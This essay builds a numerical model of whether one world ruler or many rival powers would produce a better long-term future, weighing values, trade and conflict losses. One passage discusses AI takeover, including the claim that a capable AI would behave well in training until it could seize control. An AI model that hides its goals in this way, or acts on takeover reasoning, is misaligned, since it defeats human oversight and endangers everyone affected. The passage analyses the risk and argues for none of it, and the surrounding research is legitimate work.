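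Even if moral facts exist and reflection uncovers them, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the truth will seem weird to most people and require things they don't want to do. On one view, believing a moral claim automatically gives you some motivation to act on it. A ruler then has a reason to avoid learning the truth, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. On the opposing view, you can believe a moral claim without being motivated to act on it, so he could learn the truth and do nothing about it.

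If there are no moral facts, motivation is less of a problem, because what the ruler ought to want depends on what he already wants. But he and the assessor could easily disagree about how to resolve contradictions in their own views, how much to trust intuition over elegant theory, and how far to revise the views they started with.

We can turn this into a rough estimate of p with invented numbers. Suppose half of all rulers would reflect with an open mind. If moral facts exist, perhaps 80% of those rulers would find them and a quarter of the finders would act on them, so p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 10%. If moral facts don't exist, perhaps 90% of the open-minded rulers would act on their conclusions, but only 2% of those conclusions would match the assessor's, so p is about 1%. An assessor who considers the two cases equally likely gets a p of about 5%, which raises the running example's break-even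 conflict loss from 53% to 59%.

Herd's critics press hardest on the first of those factors, the willingness to reflect. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey...* (2026), a written debate with Herd, cousin_it argues that a ruler won't accept a wise adviser, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and can now have a yes-man AI. One reader of the debate added that moral progress often comes from hardship, which a ruler with unlimited comfort could avoid forever. The reader imagined giving a three-year-old an AI that grants every request. The child would face only the challenges it asked for, and probably wouldn't grow into the best version of itself.

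Herd replies that a superintelligence wouldn't flatter a ruler by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and would remember asking. But Herd concedes that leaders collect human flatterers and commit further to bad decisions, and that some would tell the machine to flatter them too. I doubt that someone who wanted total power would be unusually willing to be contradicted, so 50% seems high for the share who would reflect with an open mind.

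### Who ends up in charge

The break-even conflict loss depends on who becomes the ruler. In the earlier example of ten equal powers with linear values that don't overlap, putting one in charge at random was worth 0.10 on average, the same as equal shares, so the break-even conflict loss was zero. If the struggle for power instead selects a ruler who does half as well as a random draw, S/B falls to one half, and the rivals can lose 50% to conflict before a singleton is better.

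That calculation assumes that ordinary people lead the rivals. But the rivals' leaders also had to win power, so they may be worse than average too. If they do 80% as well as people drawn at random, S/B is 0.5/0.8 and the break-even loss falls to 37.5%. The break-even loss therefore depends on how much worse a would-be world ruler is than the people who would otherwise run the separate powers.

Nobody has measured that gap. Herd thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average. He guesses that people who are plainly sadistic toward most others make up less than 1% of humanity, though he accepts that they are more common in positions of power. Decent people may also refuse to take over even when they could do so without bloodshed. But someone who seizes power with AI may need technical foresight more than a talent for intimidation, which would select for a different kind of person.

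In a rough research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers the same question for machines by comparing human and AI takeover. He first compares a human and an AI system chosen at random, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life sometimes still does. AI developers can reward good behaviour far more consistently, and can monitor what their systems do and even think.

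But the AI that takes over wouldn't be a random one, because a takeover would mean that some of its training had failed. Davidson argues that this is only moderately bad news about the AI's ultimate goals, because the training that failed was mainly the part meant to make it cooperative and willing to accept correction. The AI could still have learned to care about human welfare. He also thinks we know much less about the values of future AI systems than about human values, so the bad end of the range could be much worse for AI.

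Humans who take over are also a selected group, and Davidson expects many of them to be self-obsessed. A human also seems more likely than an AI to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. But people often behave badly to get something, and a ruler who already has everything has less to gain. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. His main worry about that conclusion is that developers may come to train AI systems mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, which could produce a hard-working AI that fills the future with things of no value to anyone.

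The replies on LessWrong to Forethought's note were mixed, and one reader came away from its arguments thinking that human takeover would be better. Several objected that good behaviour in training reveals little, since a capable AI with any goal would behave well until it could take over. Others pointed out that an AI with unpredictable goals is more likely to cause extinction, and argued that a bad human regime leaves more chance of recovery because a human tyrant can die or have a change of heart. Sceptics answered that a human ruler would ask a superintelligence how to live forever and secure his position, and that we can't infer much from past tyrants because they all needed other people's cooperation.

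If aligning AI systems is easy, a takeover is unlikely, and an AI that did take over might have fairly good values. If alignment is hard, a takeover is more likely and the AI's values are probably worse. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, with a 5% chance of takeover in the easy case and 45% in the hard one. Then 90% of takeovers happen in the hard case. If the AI would achieve 0.40 in the easy case and 0.05 in the hard one, the average over takeovers is 0.085, compared with 0.225 if we weighted the two cases equally. Judging a future AI ruler by today's well-behaved chatbots is roughly the same mistake as weighting them equally.

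### What a good controller would achieve

The running example sets g at 1, which is also generous, because even Herd's reformed ruler keeps a lot for pet projects. If he keeps 30% of all resources, that share has no value by the chosen standard, and value is linear in resources, then g is 0.70 and the break-even loss rises from 53% to 58%.

A ruler with good values can also make mistakes. Herd lists the risk that a basically good person fails to recognize that AI systems are sentient and never revisits the question. MacAskill and Moorhouse add false beliefs about non-moral matters and early decisions that nobody can later reverse. Davidson thinks a human ruler is more likely than an AI to blunder disastrously, for example when dealing with threats, although a human who followed AI advice could do just as well.

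The values of p and g also both depend on how strictly "close" is defined. If a controller's values count as close to the standard only when they match it almost exactly, g may be near 1 but p will be tiny. If "close" covers everyone who broadly wants people to flourish, p could be large, but many of those controllers might achieve no more than 0.20, the value used in the running example for controllers with the wrong values. An assessor who takes a high p from the loose definition and a high g from the strict one will overrate the singleton.

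### What a mediocre ruler might produce anyway

Most controllers will probably fall short of the standard, so a lot depends on v. One reason to expect a decent v is Herd's argument that a ruler with a superintelligence could make every subject richer than a king just by asking for it, while giving up almost nothing himself. If he cares about other people even slightly more than he wants them to suffer, they should do well.

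That might be enough to satisfy an assessor who mainly wants people to be free and comfortable. On a linear view, what the ruler does with the remaining resources matters much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a very rich person to satisfy ordinary appetites first and then spend the rest on whatever desire is slowest to fade. That desire might be to help others, but it might also be to collect galaxies, make blissful copies of himself or build a huge number of shrines.

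Billionaires' giving is weak evidence of how a single ruler would use resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires have about $16 trillion in total. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of the return. If a ruler likewise spent 6% of all resources on what the chosen standard values, and the rest produced nothing of value, v would be 0.06 on a linear view. The running example's break-even loss would then rise to 74%.

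The rest might produce something of value by accident, since almost any ambitious project requires knowledge and engineering, which may be valuable in themselves. But people who want a thing only for its uses tend to produce less of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example that someone who loves owning books will end up with far more of them than someone who merely finds it useful to be well read.

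Shared human tastes could also raise v. Davidson points out that most people like happiness, love, games and friendship. One LessWrong commenter added that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want comes from other people, whether love or fearful obedience, so a human ruler would at least keep humans around. Another disagreed, predicting that AI companions will be funnier, kinder and more attractive than human ones, so an uncaring ruler could replace us. In his debate with Herd, cousin_it similarly worries that a ruler rich enough to support his favourite creatures could design new favourites.

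For a linear view, the most important of these replies may be the one about distant galaxies. The commenter argued that power-seekers often have terrible plans for the people around them, but few have strong preferences about places they will never see. Most of the universe might therefore turn out fairly well even under a bad ruler. Another reader objected that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows could send out probes to gather all the reachable matter for himself. Since nearly all resources are far away, v could be close to 0 or quite high, depending on whether the ruler leaves them to other people.

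### The bandit who no longer needs his subjects

So far, v has depended on the ruler's tastes and kindness. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) gives a reason why even a completely selfish ruler might look after his subjects. Roving bandits steal everything they find, so people stop producing. A bandit who controls a territory can do better by settling down, keeping other thieves out and taking only part of what people produce, so that they have a reason to keep working. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but suppressed the roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits.

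How much such a ruler does for his subjects depends on his share of their income. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he gains from spending another dollar on policing or roads as long as that dollar raises national income by more than three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle because he profits from them.

If AI systems did all the work, another dollar spent on the subjects' health or schooling would raise national income by almost nothing, far less than three dollars. The old limit on taxes would also disappear, because the bandit left people part of their income only to keep them working, and machines work without that incentive. Davidson and colleagues point out that he would no longer depend on human soldiers and officials either.

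Part of Olson's theory still holds. He argues that a ruler who expects to lose power soon will seize property that he would otherwise have taxed for years. A secure and possibly immortal ruler should keep order and invest for the long run, so the economy could become enormous. But v depends on what the economy produces, and Olson observes that the main harms of autocracy have come from rulers' desire for military power, prestige and territory.

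Automation also removes a reason to mistreat people. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, which cousin_it takes as evidence that abuse grows with the difference in power. Herd attributes the abuse to the rubber trade and thinks a ruler who could get everything from machines would have no such motive. In reply, cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour but mistreated them anyway. Herd answers that settlers wanted their land, which a ruler with spare galaxies wouldn't need. Once subjects are neither useful nor in the way, Olson's argument no longer supports a high or a low v, so estimating v again depends on guessing the ruler's preferences.

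### When small differences become large

Guessing at preferences is harder because similar values may not reliably lead to similar futures. Carlsmith examines an argument for this in his essay on "deeper atheism". On this argument, two sets of values can agree in everyday life because people formed both by thinking about everyday cases. An agent with vast power can search a much larger range of possible worlds for the one that scores highest by its own values. In that range the two sets may no longer agree, and the agent's favourite world may be no better than a random one by anyone else's values.

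Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care mainly about preventing suffering, often have similar habits of thought and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

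If this argument is right, v is close to 0 for nearly every controller, human or not. In the running example, lowering v to 0 raises the break-even loss to 83%. The argument also lowers p, since a near miss no longer counts as close. With v at 0 and p at 1%, the break-even loss is 98%.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the argument in this strong form. He expects a great many humans to do much better than a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who replies that computer programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose, even though a face without one barely looks like a face. Values that people or machines learn may likewise go wrong in less ruinous ways than the argument implies.

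He also points out that much of the danger depends on assuming that any agent in control would be a dictator who rearranges every galaxy to suit a single formula. A controller who kept the peace and let other people decide how to use most of the resources would optimize much less hard, so small flaws in its values would do much less damage. An estimate of v should therefore include a guess about how much the controller will try to control.

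### The few numbers people have given

Hardly anyone has put figures on these questions. In a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter guessed that AI systems that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, and that aliens would achieve 50–90%. Another participant set the value of building aligned AI immediately at 100%, and gave unaligned AI 15% if people built it immediately or 25% if they waited a century. This participant gave aligned AI 50% if people waited a century, mostly because they care about the people and communities that exist now.

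The first commenter's figures are relative to human control, so we can't use them directly as v. If human control is worth 0.10 on the value scale, 10–30% of it is 0.01–0.03. The figures are also averages over all the AI systems that might take over, including any with good values, so they correspond more closely to S.

If "human control" means many human powers at peace, the figures give S/B directly, and the break-even conflict loss would be 70–90% for AI rule and 10–50% for alien rule. If the commenter had already allowed for human wars, peaceful rivals would be worth more than the baseline, so the break-even losses would be higher.

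These figures are judgements. The first commenter said they had spent about one day on the question, and guessed that everyone whose opinion would be worth deferring to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it. The second said they hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. We have no data on planets ruled by AIs or aliens to check the figures against, and both sets depend on the commenters' own moral views. I would use them to see how much the answer varies between informed guesses, rather than average them into a single estimate.

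### One person, a committee or an electorate

A single ruler is one draw from whatever process selects rulers. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer because it would reduce the chance that an exceptionally bad person gets full control. Whether a group would also improve the average outcome depends on how it makes decisions.

Take a committee of five, each with an independent 10% chance of having good values, and keep the running example's other inputs:

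| How the committee decides | Singleton value (S) | Break-even conflict loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each member controls a fifth of the resources | 0.28 | 53% |
| A majority decides everything | 0.21 | 66% |
| One good member can bargain for nearly everything that matters | 0.53 | 12% |

With equal shares, the average result is the same as with one ruler if value is proportional to resources, but extreme results are less likely. Under majority rule, three members need good values, and the chance of that is less than 1%. In the last row, the other members care little about distant galaxies and will trade them for something they want more, so one member with good values is enough, and the chance of having at least one is 41%. The members of a real committee would probably have chosen one another, so their values would be less independent than the table assumes, and a group of five might be little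 better than one person.

In a democratic world state, the people governed would elect their leaders. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a self-interested majority takes less from everyone else than an autocrat would, because its members also earn incomes in the market and heavy taxes would shrink those incomes. If the majority earns a large enough share of all income, it takes nothing and provides the ideal level of public goods. AI could undermine this result too, by making most people's labour worthless, unless citizens own a good part of the machines. But voters who lose their jobs can still vote themselves a share of the output, which an autocrat's subjects can't do.

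That should make v higher for anyone with a vote. cousin_it cites India as evidence that sharing power with the people it affects works well, saying that famines killed many millions there under British rule and stopped with independence. Those without a vote have less protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups that organized and protested, which chickens can't do. People could also design digital minds that never complain. And a majority may ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly, so a few voters with the right values may not help much.

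A democratic state could therefore have a low p and a fairly high v. With p at 1% and v at 0.40, its break-even conflict loss is 32%. A coup leader with the same p and a v of 0.05 has a break-even loss of 90%. Many governments would fall between the two. A separate paper, also called *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, treats real societies as a weighted mixture of a selfish dictatorship and an idealized democracy based on consensus. If we similarly give the democratic state three-quarters of the weight and the coup leader one-quarter, S is about 0.32 and the break-even loss is 47%.

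## Estimating what many powers would achieve at peace

If value is linear in resources and nobody trades, a hundred powers at peace produce the same expected value as a single ruler chosen at random from among them, even though a hundred sets of values shape the world instead of one. B therefore equals S, and the break-even conflict loss is zero, as it was for the ten equal powers with linear values.

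### Why breadth alone adds nothing

Let wᵢ be the share of all resources that power i controls, and let aᵢ be what that power would achieve on the value scale if it controlled everything. On a linear view, it achieves wᵢaᵢ with the share it has. If nobody trades, the total is

B = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Now suppose that one power takes over, and that each power's chance of being the one equals its share of resources. The future is worth a₁ with probability w₁, a₂ with probability w₂, and so on, which gives an expected value of

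S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The two sums are identical because the resource shares used as weights in B are the same numbers as the probabilities used as weights in S. S/B is therefore 1 and the break-even loss is zero, however good or bad the powers' values are.

This is a problem for the running example, which puts B at 0.60. If the rivals are the same sort of people as the ruler, each has a 10% chance of achieving 1 with full control and would otherwise achieve 0.20. A hundred of them at peace would then achieve 0.28 on average, the same as a single ruler. A value of 0.60 assumes that something more than doubles what they get by each using their own resources in their own way, and anyone who estimates B has to say what it is.

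Breadth narrows the range of outcomes. In the running example, a single ruler produces either 1 or 0.20, while a hundred equal powers with independent values would usually total between 0.23 and 0.33. But on the value scale, a certain 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin toss between 1 and 0, so predictability adds no value. Someone who prefers a guarantee that half the galaxies go well to a coin toss between all and none doesn't hold a linear view.

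A reader commenting on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), pointed out that a small group in power is less likely to include anyone with the right values, but more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people who have them. Concentrating power therefore only increases the variance. The reader added that this is still bad if value is concave in the share of power that good people hold, meaning that each extra share adds less value than the one before. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had intended. If the ruler is a random draw, the case for breadth therefore needs some reason to expect these diminishing returns.

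### When a tenth is enough

The equality explains the earlier tie between one superintelligence with a 10% chance of being aligned and a large population in which 10% are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the population because they are asking whether humanity would be safe, and safety isn't proportional to the share of systems that are aligned. They think humanity might survive as long as a "critical mass" of them are.

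Their preference depends on how large that critical mass is. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. If five aligned systems can protect humanity, it has about a 98% chance of surviving, compared with 10% under a single system, and the break-even conflict loss is 90%. If it takes twenty, the chance falls to about 0.2%, and humanity is fifty times more likely to survive under a single system. With a large population, it is nearly certain that roughly a tenth of the systems will be aligned, but this helps only if a tenth is enough to protect humanity.

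Joining a coalition, their other hope for humanity, may work less well for humans than for small states. Small states usually have something to offer larger ones, such as a vote or a harbour, but it isn't clear what humans could offer that an unaligned superintelligence would want.

The systems' chances of alignment also have to be independent. If every developer uses the same training method, its failure would affect every system, and the population would be as big a gamble as the single system. More variety would help, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that it might also make different systems harder to align with the same strategy. If variety cut each system's chance of alignment from 10% to 4%, the chance of getting at least five aligned systems out of 100 would fall from 98% to 37%.

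A high chance of survival may not mean a high B. If humanity lives safely on one planet while unaligned systems take the galaxies, the future scores almost zero on a linear view. Someone who holds that view therefore can't use the 98% as her estimate of B.

### How trade can multiply a minority's resources

On a linear view, the running example's B of 0.60 requires powers with good values to control half of all resources, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. These powers start with about a tenth, so trade would have to multiply their holdings by five.

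*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes how people with different moral views can gain by trading. In the purest cases, the exchange leaves the world better by each party's values. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and her friend Paul cares about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each gives up something minor for something they care about much more.

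Even opponents can trade. Ord imagines one colleague about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and another about to give the same amount to a gun-control charity. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so both colleagues would be happier if the $2,000 went to Oxfam. In our model, money that two powers spend cancelling each other out counts as conflict loss. An assessor who has already assumed in B that this spending stops should still subtract the waste she expects from c, but she shouldn't also add the saving to B as a gain from trade.

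In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) gives a numerical example of a larger dispute. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of taking over the future, and scores 100 by its own values if it wins and 0 if it loses, so it expects 50. They could instead agree to remove the 60% of suffering wild animals that the ecologists care least about, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and keep some copies of everything. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this at 60. The break-even conflict loss is then 1 − 50/60, or 17%. If quarrelling over the deal would waste a fifth of everything, both sides would do better to toss a coin and let the winner rule.

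The gains are much larger when one side wants very little. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case where most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians could take the other galaxies within reach. Since there are 20 billion galaxies available, the utilitarians would give up almost nothing, and both groups would get nearly the best future they can imagine. If the utilitarians make up 1% of the powers and a ruler from the majority would leave the other galaxies empty, then S is about 0.01 and B is close to 1 by utilitarian standards. The break-even loss is therefore 99%.

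That calculation uses a linear standard. B is high because *other people's* views are easily satisfied, so they sell distant galaxies for little in return. An assessor with a linear standard should therefore focus less on how many people agree with her and more on how many competing buyers there will be. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone whose values everyone else can easily satisfy, and who hopes to secure a great future through trade. He considers this hope less tenable than it first appears, but not doomed.

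Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists might be about ten in N of the people whose preferences are roughly linear. Suppose that a fixed fraction of altruists have the right values, that people with linear preferences end up with nearly all the resources, and that nobody else produces anything the standard values. Trade then multiplies the right values' share by ten, and the break-even loss is 90% no matter how rare altruists are. A tenfold gain would be more than the fivefold gain the running example needs.

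But the multiplier could shrink. Forethought points out that reflection with a superintelligent adviser might lead many more people to linear views, and that very rich people who want to collect galaxies would be bidding too. If everybody ends up wanting distant galaxies, none will be cheap, so the multiplier falls to one and B equals S again.

### Whether anyone holds the right view

Trade can promote the right view only if some power holds it. Suppose each power has an independent 1% chance of holding it. A lone ruler then has a 1% chance of having the right view, while the chance that at least one of 100 powers has it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If a single such power could achieve nearly full value through trade, B is 0.63, S is 0.01 and the break-even loss is 98%.

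That figure depends heavily on the assumption of "nearly full value". When at least one of the 100 powers holds the right view, the powers that hold it control 1.6% of all resources on average. Without trade, they achieve only 1.6% of full value on a linear view, so B falls back to 0.63 × 0.016, or about 0.01. If trade gets them to a tenth of full value, B is 0.063 and the break-even loss is 84%.

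Forethought's work on moral diversity includes a rough estimate of how many people have the right starting intuitions, a good way of reflecting on them, and a strong commitment to acting on the result. Multiplying a range for each gives anything from one person in four to one in a million. At one in four, 100 powers would almost certainly include someone suitable, and the break-even loss is 75%. At one in a million, they would include someone suitable only 0.01% of the time, but a lone ruler would be suitable a hundred times less often, so the break-even loss is 99%. Both futures are almost worthless by that standard, and the 99% means only that the rivals' future is less bad than the lone ruler's.

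Forethought concludes from its models that 10,000 to a million powerholders would be best, and suspects that the true optimum is higher. It assumes in these models that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do, but a hundred governments would probably differ less. If they followed only ten ideologies, they would count as ten draws rather than a hundred. The chance of including the right view would then fall to about 10%, and the break-even loss would be 90%.

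Rivals might also improve each other's values. Forethought suggests that powerful people who disagree could challenge one another in ways that a dictator's dependants would not, and that most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Someone with a rare view might develop the best case for it and persuade the others. If such exchanges raised each rival's chance of good values from 10% to 20% in the running example, the rivals would achieve 0.36 without any trade, and the break-even loss would be 22%. The benefit disappears if powerholders avoid each other and talk only to flattering AIs. A single ruler could get much of the benefit by asking a superintelligence to argue for every known value system, but Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 powerholders would do that.

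### When the first resources matter most

B can also exceed S because of how value is measured. Suppose value is the square root of the share of resources that the right values direct, and that 1% of a large number of equal powers hold those values. Their 1% share is worth √0.01, or 0.10. A lone ruler has a 1% chance of holding the right values and achieving a value of 1, so the expected value is 0.01. The break-even loss is therefore 90%, even if no one trades or changes their mind.

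| Share with the right values | Value at peace (B) | Value of a random ruler (S) | Break-even conflict loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |

The rarer the right values are, the more conflict is worth tolerating to guarantee them a small share. A majority has less to gain from the guarantee, because it would probably win the lottery for sole control.

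Value can also grow faster than resources. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would then be worth a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of everything is twice as good as a guaranteed half. For such an agent, a single ruler is better even if the rivals never fight. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare, but some collective projects work in a similar way. If a project needs 60% of all resources to achieve anything, ten equal powers who refuse to pool theirs will never complete it.

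### When trade achieves little

People who hold linear views with specific aims gain little from trading with each other. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers two people who each own a galaxy. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom, and they might build societies that are both blissful and free. Even if this achieved 99.999% of the possible value for each of them in both galaxies, it would only double what each could achieve alone. Suppose a random draw would otherwise give one of them both galaxies, for uses that are worthless to the other. The draw is worth half the maximum to each, so the break-even loss can't exceed 50%. If the best shared society achieves 70% of what each wants, the break-even loss is 29%. If it achieves less than half, they would do better to keep to their own galaxies. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal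 by a hundred different standards at once.

Similar values can make good deals harder to reach. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably strike a better deal with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship serves both gods.

Large groups may have a way around this if everyone shares a weak preference. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each wants to fill it with simulations of themselves, but they all also value happy civilizations a thousandth as much. If everyone switches to happy civilizations, each person gets a million galaxies of them, which they value a thousand times as much as one galaxy of their own simulations. A random draw for sole control would be worth no more to them than keeping their own galaxy,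 so the break-even loss by their own values is 99.9%.

But each owner would prefer everyone else to switch. Governments solve this problem with taxes, but nobody can tax independent powers, and Forethought found it surprisingly hard to design a voluntary contract that works. An assessor should therefore count this gain in B only if she expects the powers to solve the problem by themselves. She should also check that the shared preference is for something valuable by her standard, since people could agree on something worthless. A lone ruler might also fund shared goods voluntarily. On a theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds, the ruler's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in a vast universe will choose, so the ruler has a reason to spend on things they all value. If rulers reasoned this way, S would rise as well.

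Ordinary bargains have problems too. Ord points out that Victoria must be able to check that Paul has stopped eating meat, and must also believe that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Forethought expects superintelligence to make negotiation easy and contracts unbreakable, which should solve the problem of checking. But a contract can't show what Paul would have done without it, and Ord thinks contract law can't help with this. If powers can earn concessions by pretending to have planned something objectionable, some will, which is close to making a threat.

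B also depends on when the powers bargain. Forethought notes that a bargain struck today might satisfy most people with modest comforts, because they still value these highly. Once everyone is very rich, they will already have those comforts, and their remaining preferences may be linear and take far more resources to satisfy. The same powers using the same procedure could therefore achieve a high B if they settle the ownership of distant galaxies early and a low one if they wait.

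Majorities can also block trades that would do them little harm. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which MacAskill and Moorhouse observe may be, from a hedonist's perspective, the best goods that money can buy. A future majority might likewise ban the most valuable experiences because it finds them strange. This affects how we count powers. If 1% of the people in each of a hundred democracies hold the right view, and every government does what its majority wants, there may be no country where anyone is free to act on that view. If the same people all lived in one of those countries, they would have their own government to trade for them.

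*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful about institutions. It argues that even in the far future, markets can allocate goods efficiently and democracies can supply public goods and accommodate reasonable disagreement. If that is right, much of the potential gain from trade may be achievable. But letting minorities buy what they value is a constitutional choice, and an assessor needs some reason to expect most of the powers to make it.

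### Using MacAskill's 5–10%

MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from less than 1% of what it might be to 5–10%, in large part because some people might find the right values and trade with everyone else. He sets aside the risk of futures full of suffering, which he calls a big caveat.

The 0.05–0.10 figure is an average that already includes futures where a small group takes control and futures where rivals waste much of what they have. Using it as B and then subtracting conflict losses would count those losses twice.

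An assessor who trusts the figure can work backwards from it. Suppose she takes the midpoint, 0.075. She thinks there is a 30% chance that one ruler takes over and achieves 0.02, and a 70% chance that many powers persist and lose a quarter of their potential to conflict. Then

0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.75 × B = 0.075

and B is about 0.13. With S at 0.02, the break-even conflict loss is 85%. If she had used 0.075 as B, she would have got 73%, and the single ruler would have looked better than it should.

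MacAskill's figure is conditional on survival, so the quarter lost to conflict in that equation covers only conflicts that humanity survives. When she compares her own forecast of conflict with the 85%, she has to add back the wars that would kill everyone.

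## Estimating the share lost to conflict

In the running example, rivals can lose 53% of what they would achieve at peace before a singleton does as well. Whether they would lose that much depends partly on which losses we count. Rivals can destroy things in war, spend resources on weapons and guards, take risks to win races, or slowly give up what they valued in order to keep up with one another. An assessor who doesn't estimate these losses separately may leave some out of c and count others twice.

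### Which losses belong in c

Destruction in war clearly belongs in c, the share lost to conflict, weighted by the chance of war, but many wars do no permanent damage. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) cites an estimate that economies at war lose 13% of their output over ten years, or 20% in a civil war. It also cites a study of Vietnam that found the most heavily bombed regions no poorer than others 25 years later. Over billions of years, a war from which everyone recovers adds very little to c. The wars that matter most for c are those that nobody recovers from and those that leave worse powers in charge.

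Spending on arms and guards belongs in c even if no fighting occurs. In the model in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2015), rival groups arm themselves and choose whether to fight or settle. Only open conflict destroys resources, so settling avoids this destruction but not the spending on weapons. Groups that expect to settle still have a reason to arm because, as Skaperdas and Vaidya point out, the terms each side can get depend partly on how well armed it is.

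Losses from haste are harder to classify because it matters when the race happens. If established powers keep racing one another to develop new technology or settle new territory, the resulting accidents and waste count toward c. A race to decide who will rule the world, or whether anyone will, ends before either future begins, so its losses belong with those from taking control.

Competition can also make the powers' values worse, even if they never fight. The assessor should include this loss in c if her estimate of B assumes that the powers will keep their present values. If she already lowered B because she expects their values to get worse, including the loss in c would count it twice.

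| Loss | When to include it in c | How people count it twice |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction in war | Always, weighted by the chance of war | Adding the purchase price of weapons that the war destroys |
| Arms and guarding | Always, if S also allows for the singleton's policing costs | Adding military budgets to the waste from a contest model |
| Haste in races | When established powers race each other | Counting the race for world control here and again as a cost of taking control |
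| Eroded values | When B assumes that values stay the same | Lowering B for the same change |

The losses also have to be compounded rather than added, since rivals can't destroy what they have already spent. Suppose arms take 10% of everything, war destroys 20% of what remains, and changing values remove 30% of the worth of the rest. The rivals keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 of B, so c is just under 50%. Adding the three percentages would give 60%, which would wrongly put the running example's singleton ahead.

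### How much equal rivals waste on a contest

Economists often estimate spending on rivalry with a model that Gordon Tullock introduced. N equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, and rival i, who spends xᵢ, wins with probability

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + x_Nʳ)

The exponent r measures how strongly relative effort affects the chance of winning. If one of two rivals puts in twice as much effort as the other, it wins 67% of the time when r is 1, but only 53% of the time when r is 0.2. We can also treat the probability of winning as a guaranteed share of the prize, which suits a dispute over how to divide territory.

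Each rival keeps spending until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of extra winning chance. When all of them spend the same amount x, an extra dollar raises a rival's chance by r(N − 1)/(N²x). Multiplying this by V and setting the result equal to 1 gives

x = r(N − 1)V/N²

There are N rivals, so together they waste this fraction of the prize:

r(N − 1)/N

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the same formula and proves that the equilibrium is unique when r is at most 1. These are the losses for a few cases, to the nearest whole percent:

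| Number of rivals | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% | 90% |
| 100 | 20% | 50% | 99% |

When r is 1, two rivals waste less than the running example's 53% threshold and three waste more. As the number of rivals grows, each spends less, but total spending rises. When r is at most 1, the share of the prize wasted never exceeds r, however many rivals there are, so if r is below 0.53, contest spending alone can't pass the threshold.

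The formula also works for some values of r above 1, as long as no rival would do better by dropping out. Each rival's expected gain, net of the resources it uses to compete, is V[N − r(N − 1)]/N², which is positive only if r is less than N/(N − 1). That limit is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) explains that at or above this limit the expected gain is zero, so on average the rivals waste the entire prize.

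Rivals usually compete for only part of the total resources. A power might hold its home systems securely and compete only for unclaimed galaxies, so we multiply the fraction of the prize that is wasted by the share of resources that the rivals contest. Ten rivals with r at 1 would waste 90% of all resources if they contested everything, but only 18% if they contested a fifth. They would have to contest about 59% of all resources to reach the running example's threshold.

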